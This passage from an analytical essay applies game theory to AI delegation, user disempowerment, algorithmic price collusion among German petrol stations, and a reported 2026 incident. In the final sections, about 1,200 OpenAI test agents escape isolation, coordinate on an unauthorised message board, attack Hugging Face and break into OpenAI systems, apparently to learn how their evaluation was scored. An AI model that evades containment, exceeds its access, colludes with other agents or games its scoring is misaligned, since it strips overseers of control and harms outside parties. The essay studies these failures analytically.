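The estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much the delay disadvantages Anthropic. A company would not choose a delay that disadvantaged it in a one-move race where speed is always the best choice. It might in a repeated game if it hoped that rivals would respond or, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if its estimate of the danger had risen. The delay is consistent with these explanations, but Anthropic could also have needed the time anyway or been showing good faith while giving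 up little.

### Work handed to AI

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. In its October securities filing, the company reported that the share was more than 90 percent in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These figures are consistent with people writing more code than they did in 2024. If both figures count code in the same way, people could account for almost a tenth of 45 times the 2024 amount, or about 4.5 times that amount. The figures also suggest that reviewing has changed. An engineer who could read a day's code in an hour in 2024 would now need about 45 hours at the same speed, so people must read much faster, rely on AI to check the code, or leave much of it unread.

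Anthropic's policy includes a goal of logging all critical AI-development activities and having AI check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Anthropic also warns in the policy that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that people would then have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence. This is very close to the worry about delegation cascades, and it comes from a company that itself delegates work to AI.

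The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its authority, because an engineer can make every important decision and have an AI write the code. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is better evidence that authority is moving to AI, but people had also delegated part of the measurement, since Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings.

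*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. When an agent can't finish a task alone, people have to step in or accept failure, which gives someone a reason to look at what the agent did. As agents improve, people get fewer such reasons, even if nobody decides to supervise less. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

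These figures show rapid growth in delegation, but a delegation cascade also requires long chains of handovers that people can no longer follow. Neither company's figures show how many handovers a typical task involves or how often a supervisor could explain the result. Competition is not needed to explain the growth, because a developer without rivals would also want cheaper and faster research. A principal-agent model would predict more delegation as agents improve, but not how long the chains would become.

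*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examines delegation by ordinary users and shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Sharma and colleagues used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might give users a distorted picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values. For example, some users had Claude write entire personal messages and seemed to send them word for word.

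Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample), but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The rate of potentially disempowering conversations also rose over time, possibly because users came to trust Claude more, because they brought it more personal problems, or because the models changed. The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment and could not track what happened in users' lives.

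Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A developer that trained its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, as in El and Zou's experiment. This could happen even without a rival developer. A game-theoretic model with one user and one AI could explain why the user is satisfied, but explaining how the habit spreads requires a population of users and a rule for how their ratings shape later AIs.

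### Petrol prices without an agreement

A model with very few players works much better for petrol prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2024) examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report price changes to a public database almost immediately, so competitors can react quickly. The researchers did not know which stations had installed the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes.

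Stations with local competitors earned higher margins after they adopted the software, but stations without competitors did not. In markets with two stations, margins did not rise if only one adopted it. If both adopted it, margins rose by 28 percent, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

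The researchers could not see inside the software, so other explanations are possible. The software might have predicted demand better, but then stations without competitors should have benefited too. Companies may make other improvements when they buy software, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the companies' headquarters to help isolate the software's effect. Two stations might also have bought software from the same supplier, whose design could have kept their prices high without any learning.

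The theory of repeated games predicts that sellers can sustain high prices if they meet often, see each other's prices and respond quickly. The programs did not need to read each other's code or exchange threats. Drivers paid higher prices because of this cooperation, much as the public was harmed when the two loan firms reached an efficient bargain to drop their reviewers. The case may also be a mild example of institutional drift, because a law against price-fixing agreements prevents less of the harm if sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to anything. The study, like the models of repeated games, mostly leaves out how the law or the drivers would respond.

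### About 1,200 agents in July

The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 fit neither a few-player model nor an account of slow decline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

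OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. It was running them with reduced safeguards to test the full extent of their abilities. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Bargaining theory mostly concerns agents that want different things, but these agents were near-identical and had similar tasks, so they had little to bargain about. The failure also did not require years of competition or a long chain in which people lost track of their instructions. The collusion category in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* fits better, but it describes what happened without predicting when such failures will occur.

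The number of agents and their ability to communicate might matter more than bargaining. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way around its restrictions. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is about 70 percent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). The discovery helps only the agent that made it if the agents are isolated, but all 1,200 can use it within minutes if they can communicate. These numbers are invented, and near-identical agents would not search independently, so the real probability could be much higher or lower. A safety test that uses one agent could still miss this danger.

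It is also unclear how many players a model of the incident should have. A model with one player would not account for the roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack, and a model with 1,200 independent players would leave out how similar the agents were and how much they shared. A model of how information spreads through a network, with a rule for when an agent acts on the information it receives, would probably be more useful than either. Game theory could supply part of that rule if an agent's choice depends on how many others have already joined.

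METR's account is clearer about what the agents did than about why they were able to do it. Weak containment was a direct cause, and the reduced safeguards probably contributed. The agents' apparent interest in scoring suggests that training had taught them to care too much about their results. Competition might have made OpenAI hurry, but showing this would require evidence about how it chose its precautions, and a developer with no rivals could have made the same mistake. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-actor test, the incident looks more like an accident than a structural failure, because OpenAI could have prevented it with better isolation. The test gives a different result for the agents, because removing any one of the 1,200 would probably have changed very little.
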